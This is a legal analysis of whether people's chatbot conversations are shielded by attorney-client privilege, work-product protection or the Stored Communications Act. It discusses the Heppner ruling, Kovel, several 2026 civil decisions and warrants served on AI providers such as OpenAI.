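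Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he gave them to his lawyers, because a client cannot make an existing document privileged by handing it to counsel. In a footnote, Rakoff wrote that even if the information Heppner got from his lawyers was privileged at first, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling any other outsider. Roth and Wexler maintain that *Heppner* was not a waiver ruling. They are right about the main holding but overlook the footnote, which could do more damage than the rest of the opinion. Rakoff did not say whether the waiver covered only what Heppner had typed or also his original conversations with his lawyers. If it covered both, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot might expose the discussion behind it.

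### Work product

Rakoff assumed that Heppner had prepared the documents in anticipation of litigation but still refused to treat them as work product. As he read the Second Circuit's decisions, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it covers material that a lawyer or a lawyer's agent prepares or that would reveal a lawyer's strategy. Heppner had acted on his own. His lawyers said the documents did "affect" their later strategy but conceded that the documents did not "reflect" their strategy when he created them. Rakoff declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same district had protected material that a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction.

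The defence also cited a federal criminal rule that exempts a defendant's own documents from pretrial discovery. Rakoff found the rule irrelevant because agents had seized these documents under a warrant that nobody challenged.

Roth and Wexler call the work-product ruling an error because the federal civil and criminal rules both expressly cover documents that parties make themselves, though they concede that prosecutors might have shown a substantial need for these documents. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026), answering earlier critics with a similar objection, argues that Rakoff had little choice. The Second Circuit had said in a 2003 criminal case that the doctrine protects material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and trial judges must follow an appeals court's precedent even if it might soon be overturned. The paper acknowledges that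 he might have distinguished the 2003 case. Roth and Wexler's argument is stronger for people without lawyers. On February 10, the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT exchanges of a woman who was representing herself in a civil suit.

### What *Kovel* protects

Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have worked like a skilled professional acting as the lawyers' agent, in which case attorney-client privilege could have covered the chats. He was referring to *Kovel*, the 1961 decision that extended the privilege to some conversations with accountants.

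Kovel was a former tax agent who worked for a law firm. A grand jury investigating Hopps, one of the firm's clients, wanted to know why Hopps had sent Kovel a statement of his assets and debts. Kovel refused to answer, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), Judge Henry Friendly rejected both the government's view that talks with an accountant are never privileged and Kovel's view that his job at a law firm made all of them privileged.

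Friendly started with a client who speaks a foreign language. The lawyer might send him to an interpreter, have an employee who knows the language sit in on the meeting, or ask a linguist to interview him and summarise his story. The client might also bring his own interpreter. Friendly saw no reason to protect some of these conversations and not others, because laypeople should not have to anticipate "niceties perceptible only to judges". He applied the same reasoning to accountants because he considered accounting a foreign language to many lawyers.

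Friendly also held that there is no privilege if the client wants only accounting work, or wants the accountant's advice instead of the lawyer's. The privilege also does not apply if the client talks to his own accountant first and consults a lawyer about the same matter afterwards. Friendly admitted that this last distinction might look "rather arbitrary". In a footnote, he left open whether a client could sometimes use an accountant as his own agent for passing information to a lawyer. The appeals court set aside the contempt judgment and sent the case back because nobody had established why Hopps was dealing with Kovel instead of his lawyer.

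Roth and Wexler base their main criticism of *Heppner* on *Kovel*. They argue that the test is whether the helper was necessary to the lawyer's services, and that it has never mattered whether the lawyer or the client chose the helper. *Kovel* supports them where the client brings his own interpreter or accountant to a meeting with the lawyer. It gives them less support where the client talks to the helper alone, because Friendly's example there was a lawyer who engaged an accountant and sent the client to him. Roth and Wexler can also point to a 2020 Second Circuit decision that preserved the privilege even though the client had hired the outside consultants.

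Heppner's situation falls between Friendly's examples of a client who sees his accountant before a lawyer and a client whose lawyer sends him to an accountant. Heppner already had lawyers when he turned to Claude, but he did so on his own initiative. *Kovel* neither requires nor rules out extending its protection to him, and Rakoff did not discuss this gap.

A later case, the Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Ackert* (1999), creates a harder problem for chatbot users. David Ackert, an investment banker at Goldman Sachs, had pitched a tax-saving investment to Paramount. Paramount's tax lawyer then met with Ackert several times to learn how the deal would work so he could advise the company on it. When the tax authorities questioned Ackert years later, Paramount claimed privilege for those meetings and lost on appeal. *Kovel* protects a helper who clarifies what a client and a lawyer tell each other,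 but Ackert was supplying information of his own, so the meetings weren't privileged even though he had helped the lawyer.

In the same conversation, a chatbot can turn a client's jumbled account into a clear timeline, which resembles the interpreting in *Kovel*, and suggest defences that neither the client nor the lawyer had considered, which resembles the banker's work in *Ackert*. Heppner's reports outlined strategy and legal arguments, so they seem to contain a good deal of the second kind of help. Roth and Wexler acknowledge in a footnote that he might have lost under their test.

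### A notepad or someone to talk to

Other critics would avoid the necessity test. In *United States v. Heppner*, an essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog, Guo (2026) compares a chatbot to a client's notepad. Courts have protected notes that clients typed in Google Docs for their lawyers without asking whether Google was a necessary helper. On this view, a client who uses a chatbot confidentially to prepare for a meeting with her lawyer should get the same protection.

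Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded an AI company for courts, make the related argument that Rakoff mistook software for a person. They argue that the law treats disclosure to outsiders as a loss of secrecy because an outsider might testify, have to produce the information, or choose to pass it on. They think Claude presents none of these dangers.

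Langan and colleagues defend the ruling by applying McCormack and Klapper's own test. Researchers have extracted passages of training data from many language models, including large parts of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Langan and colleagues therefore think that if a provider trains a model on users' messages, a distinctive sentence from one user's prompt could, at least in theory, appear in an answer to somebody else. Some chatbots can also retrieve what a user told them in earlier sessions. And a chatbot composes new replies, as a person in a conversation does, whereas a word processor only stores and displays what its user types.

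The training risk is real but probably small for any one client. A novel appears many times in a training set, while a defendant's account of his own finances may appear once. Langan and colleagues accept that a court might consider such a risk reasonable. The FBI obtained Heppner's documents from his home, where agents could equally have found a paper notebook. Memory across sessions only weakly distinguishes AI chats from Google Docs, which also keeps everything its user writes.

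The point about new replies is more persuasive, and Roth and Wexler agree with it even though they oppose the ruling. They write that people use chatbots to acquire expertise, not just to record their thoughts. If courts treated a chatbot as a notepad, a client could keep a consultation with it secret even when the same consultation with a human expert would not be protected. Roth and Wexler suggest that chatbots may belong somewhere between a notepad and a human expert, perhaps with a test that is easier to meet than necessity. At a minimum, they would let clients try to meet the ordinary necessity test.

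Curl and Kshirsagar object that Rakoff treated Claude as software when he asked whether it could have a professional relationship with Heppner, but as a third party when he asked whether Heppner had kept his messages confidential. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Anthropic is a third party whatever Claude is, and Rakoff's footnote on waiver named both. Confidentiality depends on what Anthropic may do with the messages, and *Kovel* on what Claude added to them, so neither requires deciding whether a machine can be a party to a conversation.

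The best defence of the ruling is practical. After any search, a suspect can claim that he wrote everything on his computer for his lawyer, and a judge can rarely disprove it. Requiring a lawyer's instruction gives courts a fact they can check and lets clients know in advance whether they are protected, which the Supreme Court thought essential in *Upjohn*. Roth and Wexler share part of this worry, warning that too broad a privilege might encourage people to launder unprotected communications through an AI system. They would keep the burden of proof on the client. But a clear rule protects only people who know about it, and few people ask a lawyer before using a chatbot.

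### Who can afford a human helper

Curl and Kshirsagar object that the ruling favours clients with money. A client who doesn't speak English may keep the privilege if she pays a human interpreter, but may lose it if she uses an AI translator. They put the hourly price of an interpreter at $50 to $150, a paralegal at $100 to $200, and a forensic accountant at $300 to $500. Roth and Wexler describe a shortage of free counsel as well, with public defenders in San Francisco so overloaded that they risked jail for contempt rather than accept more cases.

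Heppner was wealthy. Testimony at his trial showed that he had spent $59 million on improvements to his Dallas house (Kelly, 2026, *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*). He lost his privilege claim partly because he had acted without his lawyers' direction, and a rich client who asked a knowledgeable friend for help without that direction would probably lose too.

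A lawyer can give such a direction in one sentence, so this part of the inequality is easy to fix. The confidentiality part is harder. Anthropic does not by default train its models on what customers enter into its business products, as Langan and colleagues note, but a client with little money is more likely to use the free version. Rakoff did not decide whether a lawyer's instruction and a service with stricter terms would together be enough. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads his decision narrowly, as a ruling about a non-lawyer who used a public tool that had disclaimed privacy. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* advises lawyers that their direction must be genuine and documented, and that a label added afterwards is not enough.

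Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get a lawyer's advice, so it cannot cover someone who has no lawyer and is not looking for one. Such a person has to rely on work-product protection or on a new privilege.

### Two clients under the *Kovel* test

Suppose the police charge Dana, a cashier, with stealing from the till. Her public defender can see her for 20 minutes. The night before their meeting, she gives a chatbot six months of work schedules and text messages and asks it for a timeline and a list of what her lawyer needs to know. She takes a printout of the response with her.

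Dana has a good argument, because she wants her lawyer's advice and the chatbot is reorganising her own information, as an interpreter would. A court would have to decide whether she needed the help. Roth and Wexler say that a lawyer's lack of time should count as need, since a lawyer with unlimited time could also learn accounting or a foreign language. The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, would be less receptive, because it requires a helper to be "nearly indispensable" or to serve some specialised purpose. Without a limit, Roth and Wexler's argument would let every busy lawyer's client claim necessity. It is strongest where the lawyer can swear that she could not have prepared the case properly without the timeline.

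Rakoff would probably rule against Dana because she acted on her own and used a public chatbot. An instruction from her lawyer beforehand could improve her position. Friendly wrote that a lawyer may direct a client to a helper "either in the specific case or generally", so a public defender's office might put a standing instruction in its first letter to every client. The office would probably have to choose the service too, since Friendly had in mind an accountant the lawyer had hired. If Dana went on to ask the chatbot whether she should plead guilty, a judge could protect the timeline and still order her to disclose that exchange.

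Suppose Martin's lawyer advises him to accept a plea offer on a tax charge. Martin pastes the lawyer's email into a chatbot and asks whether the advice is right and what the lawyer has missed. He is seeking the chatbot's opinion, which *Kovel* expressly excludes from the privilege. Roth and Wexler agree that the privilege would not cover every such request for a second opinion, but they would let Martin try to prove that his lawyer could not do the necessary analysis. Under Rakoff's footnote, Martin may also have waived the privilege for the email.

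If Martin had paid another lawyer to review the plea offer, that conversation would have been privileged. This difference in protection is hard on clients who cannot afford a second lawyer, but removing it would require a privilege for the chatbot's own advice, which *Kovel* does not provide.

### After the ruling

A Manhattan jury convicted Heppner in May 2026 of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and false statements to auditors. In October he replaced his lawyers, and the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date. Kelly reports that Heppner plans to appeal. The appeal would go to the Second Circuit. If his new lawyers raise the issue of the chats, that court could decide whether Rakoff correctly applied *Kovel* and the circuit's work-product cases.

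Until then, no other judge has to follow him, just as he did not have to follow *Shih*. According to Langan and colleagues in June 2026, his decision was the only one by a federal district court on whether a defendant who has a lawyer keeps the privilege when he uses a chatbot without the lawyer's direction. In September, Roth and Wexler named no other court that had accepted the government's position on attorney-client privilege. The decision also does not bind state courts, as AALRR's *Court Rules Client’s AI Communications Were Not Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) points out for California.

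Lawyers still expect their opponents to cite *Heppner*. In *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery*, Ward (2026) warns lawyers for injured people that defendants will soon demand every exchange their clients have had with an AI about the case. He describes a client who typed the facts of a car crash into ChatGPT before her first meeting with a lawyer. Her situation is closer than Heppner's to that of the client in Friendly's example, who saw his own accountant before a lawyer.

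## Four civil rulings that protected chats as work product

Heppner's case was criminal. In four civil cases between February and June 2026, judges mostly sided with litigants whose opponents sought information about their AI use. All four rulings relied on work-product protection, which shields material prepared for litigation, and none held that attorney-client privilege covered a chat. Three of the four AI users represented themselves.

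| Case (2026) | Who used AI | What the opponent wanted | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February 10 | Sohyon Warner, without a lawyer, used ChatGPT | Everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit | She need not hand over anything |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March 30 | Archie Morgan, without a lawyer, used a tool he would not name | The tool's name, and limits on putting confidential documents into AI | He must name the tool, and both sides must accept new limits |
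| *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Texas Business Court, June 3 | Kris Tate, whose company had lawyers, used ChatGPT | His chats | He may withhold most of them, but his company must list the discovery documents it shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York trial court, June 4 | John Recchio, without a lawyer, used ChatGPT | His prompts, uploads and outputs, directly from OpenAI | OpenAI need not produce them |

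### People representing themselves

Sohyon Warner was suing the fuel-pump maker Gilbarco in an employment dispute. Her lawyers had withdrawn, and she said she was using ChatGPT "solely to assist with drafting text", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. Gilbarco's lawyers questioned her at length about AI during her deposition, then asked the court to make her turn over all documents and information about her use of it in the lawsuit.

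In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), federal magistrate judge Anthony Patti gave several reasons for denying Gilbarco's request for all information about Warner's use of AI. Gilbarco had filed its motion 18 days after discovery closed, Warner's use of AI was at most marginally relevant, and the request was disproportionate. Patti added that even if the material were otherwise discoverable, it would be work product, which a litigant without a lawyer can claim. He spent only a paragraph on work product, and his other reasons were enough to deny the request, so he would have reached the same result without it.

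In that paragraph, Patti also rejected Gilbarco's argument that Warner had waived any protection by typing her work into ChatGPT. This argument would be stronger against attorney-client privilege, which a client usually loses by telling any outsider what she told her lawyer. Work-product protection exists to stop one side from exploiting the other's preparation, so a litigant normally loses it only by giving the material to an opponent or making it much easier for an opponent to get. Patti held that using ChatGPT did not amount to disclosure to an opponent.

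Patti added that chatbots are "tools, not persons", but the ruling didn't need this point, because Warner could show the draft to a person, such as her sister, without losing protection. Protection depends on whether OpenAI is likely to pass Warner's chats to Gilbarco. Above the Law's *The Heppner and Warner Rulings* (2026) objects that Patti ignored the provider's ability to keep chats and train on them. The criticism is fair, but considering this probably wouldn't have changed the result. Training would help Gilbarco only if a later model reproduced Warner's own words and Gilbarco's lawyers happened to see them.

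Patti also accepted Warner's argument that Gilbarco's theory "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment". He applied the same protection to two reports from Gilbarco's internal investigations that Warner wanted. After reading them privately, he let the company withhold them.

In the second case, Archie Morgan claimed that V2X, a defence contractor, had fired him because of his race and national origin and in retaliation for his complaints. V2X had given him confidential documents under a protective order, which limits who may see material that the parties exchange. It wanted to know which AI tool he was using so that it could check the tool's safeguards, but it did not ask for his chats. Morgan replied that his choice of tool was itself work product.

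In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), federal magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell examined the law more fully than Patti had. She explained that before 1970, some federal courts had protected only what lawyers prepared. A 1970 amendment extended the civil rule to material prepared "by or for" a party, and courts have since used it to protect diaries and personal notes. She thought it especially important to protect people without lawyers, who must act as both party and advocate.

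She also addressed storage and training. Nearly all electronic messages pass through some company's systems, and a federal appeals court has held that people can still reasonably expect their emails to be private from government searches. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots, because many are designed to draw out personal information. She also wrote that a chat was highly unlikely to reach an opponent "absent some legal process to compel it". Discovery is such a process, but an opponent's power to demand a document can't be enough to waive its protection, or no document would ever be protected.

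Morgan still had to name the AI tool he used, because he could not explain how its name would reveal his strategy. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from putting confidential documents into an AI system unless the provider's contract prohibits training on them, restricts their disclosure to others and lets the user delete them. She admitted that this would rule out most free or cheap chatbots and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Morgan had complained that V2X's law firm had its own AI systems.

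Roth and Wexler call her work-product ruling arguably dictum, a remark that a judge does not need to make to decide the case. Morgan had objected on work-product grounds, so she had a reason to consider whether the rule covered him. But she could have assumed that it did and still ordered him to name the tool. Nothing V2X requested depended on whether using a chatbot waives protection. Her order does not bind other judges either way, but two of them soon adopted her reasoning.

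One ruling came from Rhonda Fischer, a judge on New York's Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. John Recchio was a defendant representing himself in a dispute over a company called Alpha Tech Lending. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI, rather than Recchio, for the prompts, uploads and outputs used for his court filings and his messages to them, along with anything that mentioned them, the company or the claims.

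In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), Fischer quashed the subpoena. The plaintiffs had cited *Heppner*, but she quoted *Morgan* at length and called its reasoning persuasive. She did not explain how that reasoning fitted New York's narrower rule, under which the person claiming protection must show that he prepared the material "solely in anticipation of litigation". The subpoena could have covered anything Recchio had typed about the company for any reason, and Fischer did not read the chats to check which ones met that test. *Assini* is stronger authority than *Morgan* in one respect, because the plaintiffs had actually demanded the chats, but its reasoning comes almost entirely from the part of *Morgan* that may be dictum.

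Commentary can make these decisions look more independent than they are. For example, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Fischer a sentence about users reasonably expecting "some privacy and confidentiality" from chatbots, but she was quoting Dominguez Braswell.

### A client who already had lawyers

The Texas case is the closest to Heppner's. It arose from a dispute over the buyout of a car dealership (Martínez, 2026, *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product*). Kris Tate, who ran the plaintiff company, had used ChatGPT to think through the litigation. He was not a lawyer, and his company's lawyers had not directed him to use it. The defendants argued that a non-lawyer's chats with an AI could not be work product and that using ChatGPT waived any protection.

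Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats in camera and ruled mostly for Tate's company, but ordered it to produce a few pages that did not qualify. *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* (Schwegmann and Barnes, 2026) explains that he relied on the wording of Texas's civil rule. The rule protects work done "by or for a party" who expects a lawsuit, so it did not matter that no lawyer had been involved. He followed *Warner* and *Morgan* on waiver. He disagreed with *Heppner* and wrote that Texas had "a different standard" (quoted by Ogletree Deakins).

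The Texas standard may not be so different from the federal one, since the federal civil rule has the same "by or for" wording, as Schwegmann and Barnes point out. *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026), from ACEDS, a professional body for e-discovery specialists, calls the Texas language an outlier and warns lawyers not to rely on the decision in federal court. The warning is still sound, because some federal courts have not followed the wording of their own rule.

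The most important example is *United States v. Davis* (1981). The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in Texas, held that material prepared by a client is not work product. Roth and Wexler cite a 2017 case in which a federal judge in Alabama likewise denied work-product protection to notes a defendant had emailed himself on topics he wanted to discuss with his lawyers. Tate's chats might therefore be protected in a Texas state court but not in a federal court there. A litigant like Morgan would have a better chance of avoiding *Davis*, because he could argue that he prepared the material as his own advocate.

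*Davis* is hard to reconcile with a rule that names the party separately from the party's lawyer. It also discourages clients from writing things down before they meet their lawyers, which is the harm the Supreme Court wanted to prevent in *Hickman*.

### Why Heppner lost and they won

Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the "lone outlier" and say that all four civil decisions distinguish it because Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. This is true of *Morgan*, and *Assini* adopted *Morgan*'s reasoning. But Patti did not mention *Heppner*, which Rakoff had decided from the bench the same day. Kris Tate had also acted without his lawyers, and Dorfman reached a different result on these similar facts.

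Dominguez Braswell's second reason was that *Heppner* was a criminal case and the civil rule protects a party's own work. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the federal criminal discovery rule also covers documents made by the defendant. Precedent better explains the different outcomes, because none of the four civil judges had to follow the Second Circuit decisions Rakoff relied on.

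The type of case cannot explain a Massachusetts ruling from the summer of 2026 either. A plaintiff in a civil suit had asked his girlfriend to upload materials to ChatGPT and have it generate information and documents. His lawyers had no part in the decision to use ChatGPT. Judge Debra Squires-Lee found the case "more akin to" *Heppner* and refused to protect the prompts or the answers, according to New England Biz Law Update (2026). *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend* (Berkman, 2026) reports that she distinguished *Morgan*.

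Her decision conflicts with Dorfman's, and the text of the rules supports his. The Massachusetts civil rule also covers documents prepared "by or for" a party, and a girlfriend who prepares documents at a party's request would seem to be preparing them for him. For now, someone without a lawyer has a fairly strong claim to protect chats about a civil case, while the result for a client who has a lawyer but uses a chatbot on his own may depend on the court. All of these are trial-court rulings. *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) noted in June that no appeals court had considered the question. Dorfman's ruling was a minute entry that he did not intend to be final.

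### What an opponent can still obtain

Work-product protection covers a chat only if the user was preparing for litigation. If the tenant asks ChatGPT about the March rent after receiving an eviction notice, she has a good claim to this protection. A question she asked in February about how to stretch her wages until the end of March would probably not be protected, even if the landlord later sued.

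Reyes (2026) imagines a harder case in *Work Product Is Not for Sale*. A cook slips on a wet floor in a Dallas taqueria and leaves in an ambulance, and that night the owner uses ChatGPT to write a timeline for a lawyer. Under Texas law, the owner must show that a reasonable person would have expected litigation and that the timeline was prepared for it. Reyes thinks the timeline should qualify, but a routine incident report would not become work product just because a chatbot summarised it. New York's "solely" test could defeat the owner's claim if the timeline was also meant to help prevent another fall.

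People also use chatbots to plan actions they later have to defend in court. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a March 2026 Delaware decision in which a judge found that a gaming company's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance to breach a $500 million acquisition agreement. Advice on carrying out a business plan does not become preparation for a lawsuit just because the plan leads to one.

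An opponent can still obtain a chat that qualifies as work product by showing a substantial need for it. This will usually be difficult, because the opponent can question the user under oath about the same facts. An opponent would have a better chance of obtaining the taqueria owner's timeline if the owner died and no other witness remembered who had been in the kitchen.

Dominguez Braswell wrote that only lawyers and other representatives receive the stronger federal protection for opinions and legal theories, although Roth and Wexler cite courts that have extended it to people representing themselves. The difference could matter to someone like Warner, because if she asks a chatbot to list the weaknesses in her case, her opponent may obtain that list more easily than the same list in a lawyer's memo. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) predicts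 that opponents will increasingly argue over which level of protection applies.

Tate's company also had to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT, including any covered by the protective order. Dorfman based this on *Morgan*, but a list of documents reveals more than a tool's name does, because it may show the defendants which documents Tate considered important. In a 1985 case that Dominguez Braswell cited, a federal appeals court had protected a lawyer's selection of documents for that reason. The defendants' best answer is that they need to know which of their confidential documents Tate uploaded to find out whether he misused them.

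Uploading those documents may have violated the protective order even though it did not waive Tate's work-product protection. ACEDS explains that waiver depends on whether an opponent is likely to see the material, while a protective order typically forbids showing it to anyone outside a fixed list of people. Dorfman did not decide whether anyone had breached the order.

Expert witnesses have even less protection, because the other side is entitled to test their methods. In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group suing Shell, to produce the AI prompts its expert had used to narrow the documents for her report. The foundation objected, and the law firm Spencer Fane reported in July that the order was on hold until the trial judge ruled.

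## United States v. Kim: warrants and subpoenas served on the provider

In June 2026, Richard Kim, a defendant in Manhattan, tried to keep prosecutors from getting his chats. That same month, Fischer stopped civil plaintiffs from getting John Recchio's chats from OpenAI. Kim, formerly of Goldman Sachs, had run a startup called Zero Edge. In a 2025 press release, *Tech Company CEO Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office alleged that he had taken about $4 million of the company's funding to make leveraged cryptocurrency trades and gamble in an online casino. The case went to Judge Lorna Schofield, who sits on the same court as Rakoff.

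On June 15 Kim's public defenders asked Schofield to quash (cancel) the government's demand to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records. The court reporter Matthew Russell Lee (2026) writes in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* that they argued the demand was too broad and covered the wrong dates, and that the records would reveal work product and the substance of Kim's privileged conversations with them. Schofield told OpenAI the same day not to respond until she had ruled. She denied the motion on June 22.

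### Why privilege did not stop the warrant

The demand is described as a subpoena in Lee's headline but as a warrant in Schofield's order. Someone who receives a subpoena can usually withhold privileged records until a judge rules on them. A warrant lets the government take the records first, because a judge has already found probable cause, normally after hearing only the government's side. Schofield's decision is consistent with the 2025 ruling that Roth and Wexler cite, which was against letting users block such warrants in advance.

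A common reason for keeping suspects out of the process is that they might destroy evidence. This reason is weak when a company holds the records, because investigators can require an online service to preserve an account for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. Schofield's one-week pause therefore did little to hinder the prosecutors.

A better reason is that privilege attaches to particular messages. Kim may have repeated his lawyers' advice in some chats, but that would not protect a chat about a casino, and nobody could separate the two without reading them. OpenAI could not have sorted them because it did not know what Kim had discussed with his lawyers. This supports letting the records leave OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why the government should be the first to read them.

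### Who reads the records first

Investigators often leave the sorting to a privilege team, or filter team, of government lawyers and agents who are not working on the case. This is quick, but it lets government employees make the first decision about a privilege claimed against the government. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, rejected a filter team for files that agents had seized from a Baltimore law firm, because deciding what is privileged is a judge's job.

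A judge can instead appoint a special master, as one in New York did in 2018 after the FBI searched the office of Michael Cohen, then Donald Trump's lawyer. This is slower, and someone has to pay the special master. If there are only a few documents, the judge can read them in camera, as Dorfman did with Kris Tate's chats.

A court may also let the defence review the material first. In the 2025 prosecution of James Comey, the former FBI director, a U.S. District Court in Virginia declined to authorise the government's filter plan until it had resolved several legal questions. After a hearing, the judge supervising the review ordered the government to give the material to Comey's lawyers so they could claim privilege.

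This order of events would suit chat logs particularly well. Filter teams usually start by searching for lawyers' names and email addresses, but the only participants in a chat log are the user and the model, and a user may write "my lawyer thinks I should plead" without naming anyone. To find every such message, a filter team would have to read the whole log, including anything the user had said about his health or marriage. The defendant's lawyers could find the privileged parts without exposing the rest to the government.

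However, a suspect can take part only if he knows about the warrant. Kim had been under indictment for months and had lawyers, but someone under secret investigation may not learn of the disclosure until long after investigators have read his chats. Even a prompt objection may come after the seizure. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took two laptops, a phone and other devices. Later that day, the newspaper's lawyers asked the government not to read the devices' contents, partly because of attorney-client privilege, according to a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2026). In February the court had granted part of the newspaper's request to have the devices returned (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026).

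### What each kind of demand can obtain

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what online services may disclose and specifies what the government must do to compel disclosure. It distinguishes the contents of communications from other records about an account.

| Demand | What the government needs | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation; usually no judge's approval in advance | Name, address, payment details, login times and internet addresses |
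| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts giving a judge reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the account, but not its contents |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, which a judge must find | All of the above and the contents of communications |

The Act's text would let the government obtain some contents without a warrant, including messages more than 180 days old. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large technology companies have since demanded one nationwide. OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content to American law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has a looser policy that mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

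Suppose the landlord's house burns down and a detective suspects the tenant. The request to OpenAI would go roughly like this:

1. The detective asks OpenAI to preserve the tenant's account, which requires no judge.
2. He serves a subpoena with her email address and gets her name, payment details and login times.
3. He gives a judge a sworn statement of why her chats are likely to contain evidence of arson, and the judge issues a warrant.
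4. He submits the warrant through OpenAI's online portal. OpenAI's staff check that it is valid and identifies the account. They may notify the tenant unless a court has ordered them to keep quiet.
5. OpenAI exports the prompts and replies that it still holds, so the result depends on its retention practices, which *The New York Times v. OpenAI* put in dispute.

Someone then has to separate any privileged chats from the rest, and the tenant can't help identify them if she hasn't heard of the warrant. The Act also lets a provider disclose information voluntarily in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. This option drew scrutiny after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. The Act does not apply when agents find copies on a suspect's own computer, as they did in Heppner's case.

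### An email law applied to chatbots

The Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, and a remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. A chatbot does some of both, but Congress was thinking of services that carried messages between people or rented out computing power.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argues that the Act nevertheless covers AI providers and requires a warrant for their users' chats. She points out that for more than 20 years courts have treated the data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as contents. She therefore considers prompts and chatbot replies to be the contents of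 communications. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance-law experts she cites, reach the same conclusion about prompts based on the statute's history.

It is still unsettled which kind of service a chatbot is. The federal agent who applied for the first known warrant for ChatGPT data cited the provisions for both kinds without choosing between them. Pfefferkorn thinks the application suggests the government accepts that the Act applies, but she admits that the agent may have copied it from his usual template for email warrants.

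The question matters because a chat service may not meet the conditions of either category. The rules for communication services protect messages in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage during transmission or storage for backup. A chat history that the user keeps and rereads does not clearly fit either definition. The rules for remote computing services protect data only if the provider is not authorised to access it for purposes other than storage and processing. A company that trains models on chats, or has its staff read them for signs of misuse, arguably has such authority. In 2024 a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta in a murder case where the defendant wanted the victim's messages. The state's supreme court then took up the case.

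Pfefferkorn's reading of "contents" is the more natural one, but the argument from access is serious. If it succeeded, misuse monitoring could cause users to lose a legal protection they now seem to have. The Act would no longer stop the provider from giving chats to anyone who asked, and the police would need a warrant only if the Fourth Amendment required one.

### Civil litigants who ask the provider

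If the Act applies, the tenant's landlord cannot get her chats by sending OpenAI a civil subpoena, because the Act's list of circumstances in which a provider may disclose contents does not include one. In the leading case, *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple sought a website publisher's emails from his email provider to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product. A California appeals court refused to allow it.

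The Act's rule would have been a firmer basis for Fischer's decision in *Assini* than work-product protection, which she relied on. The rule would also cover a chat in which Recchio asked about the company for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes Fischer's ruling as among the first on when an AI company must hand over chat records.

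The landlord can still demand the chats from the tenant herself, and a court can order her to export them or consent to their release. He can also subpoena OpenAI for non-content records, such as her login times, because the Act limits disclosure of those records only when they would go to the government.

The Fourth Amendment does not limit civil discovery, so losing its protection would let the landlord demand nothing new. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) nevertheless warns that data outside the amendment becomes available to private litigants in ordinary discovery.

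### Carpenter, Chatrie and records held by a company

For decades, people had little constitutional protection for information they gave to businesses. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank customer could not object when the government obtained his records from the bank, and it applied the same rule to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Under this third-party doctrine, someone who voluntarily hands over information takes the risk that the recipient will pass it to the police. Read literally, the doctrine would cover every message typed into a chatbot.

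*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating robberies had obtained a week of a suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, because the records gave "an intimate window into a person's life" and people hardly choose to share their movements by carrying a phone.

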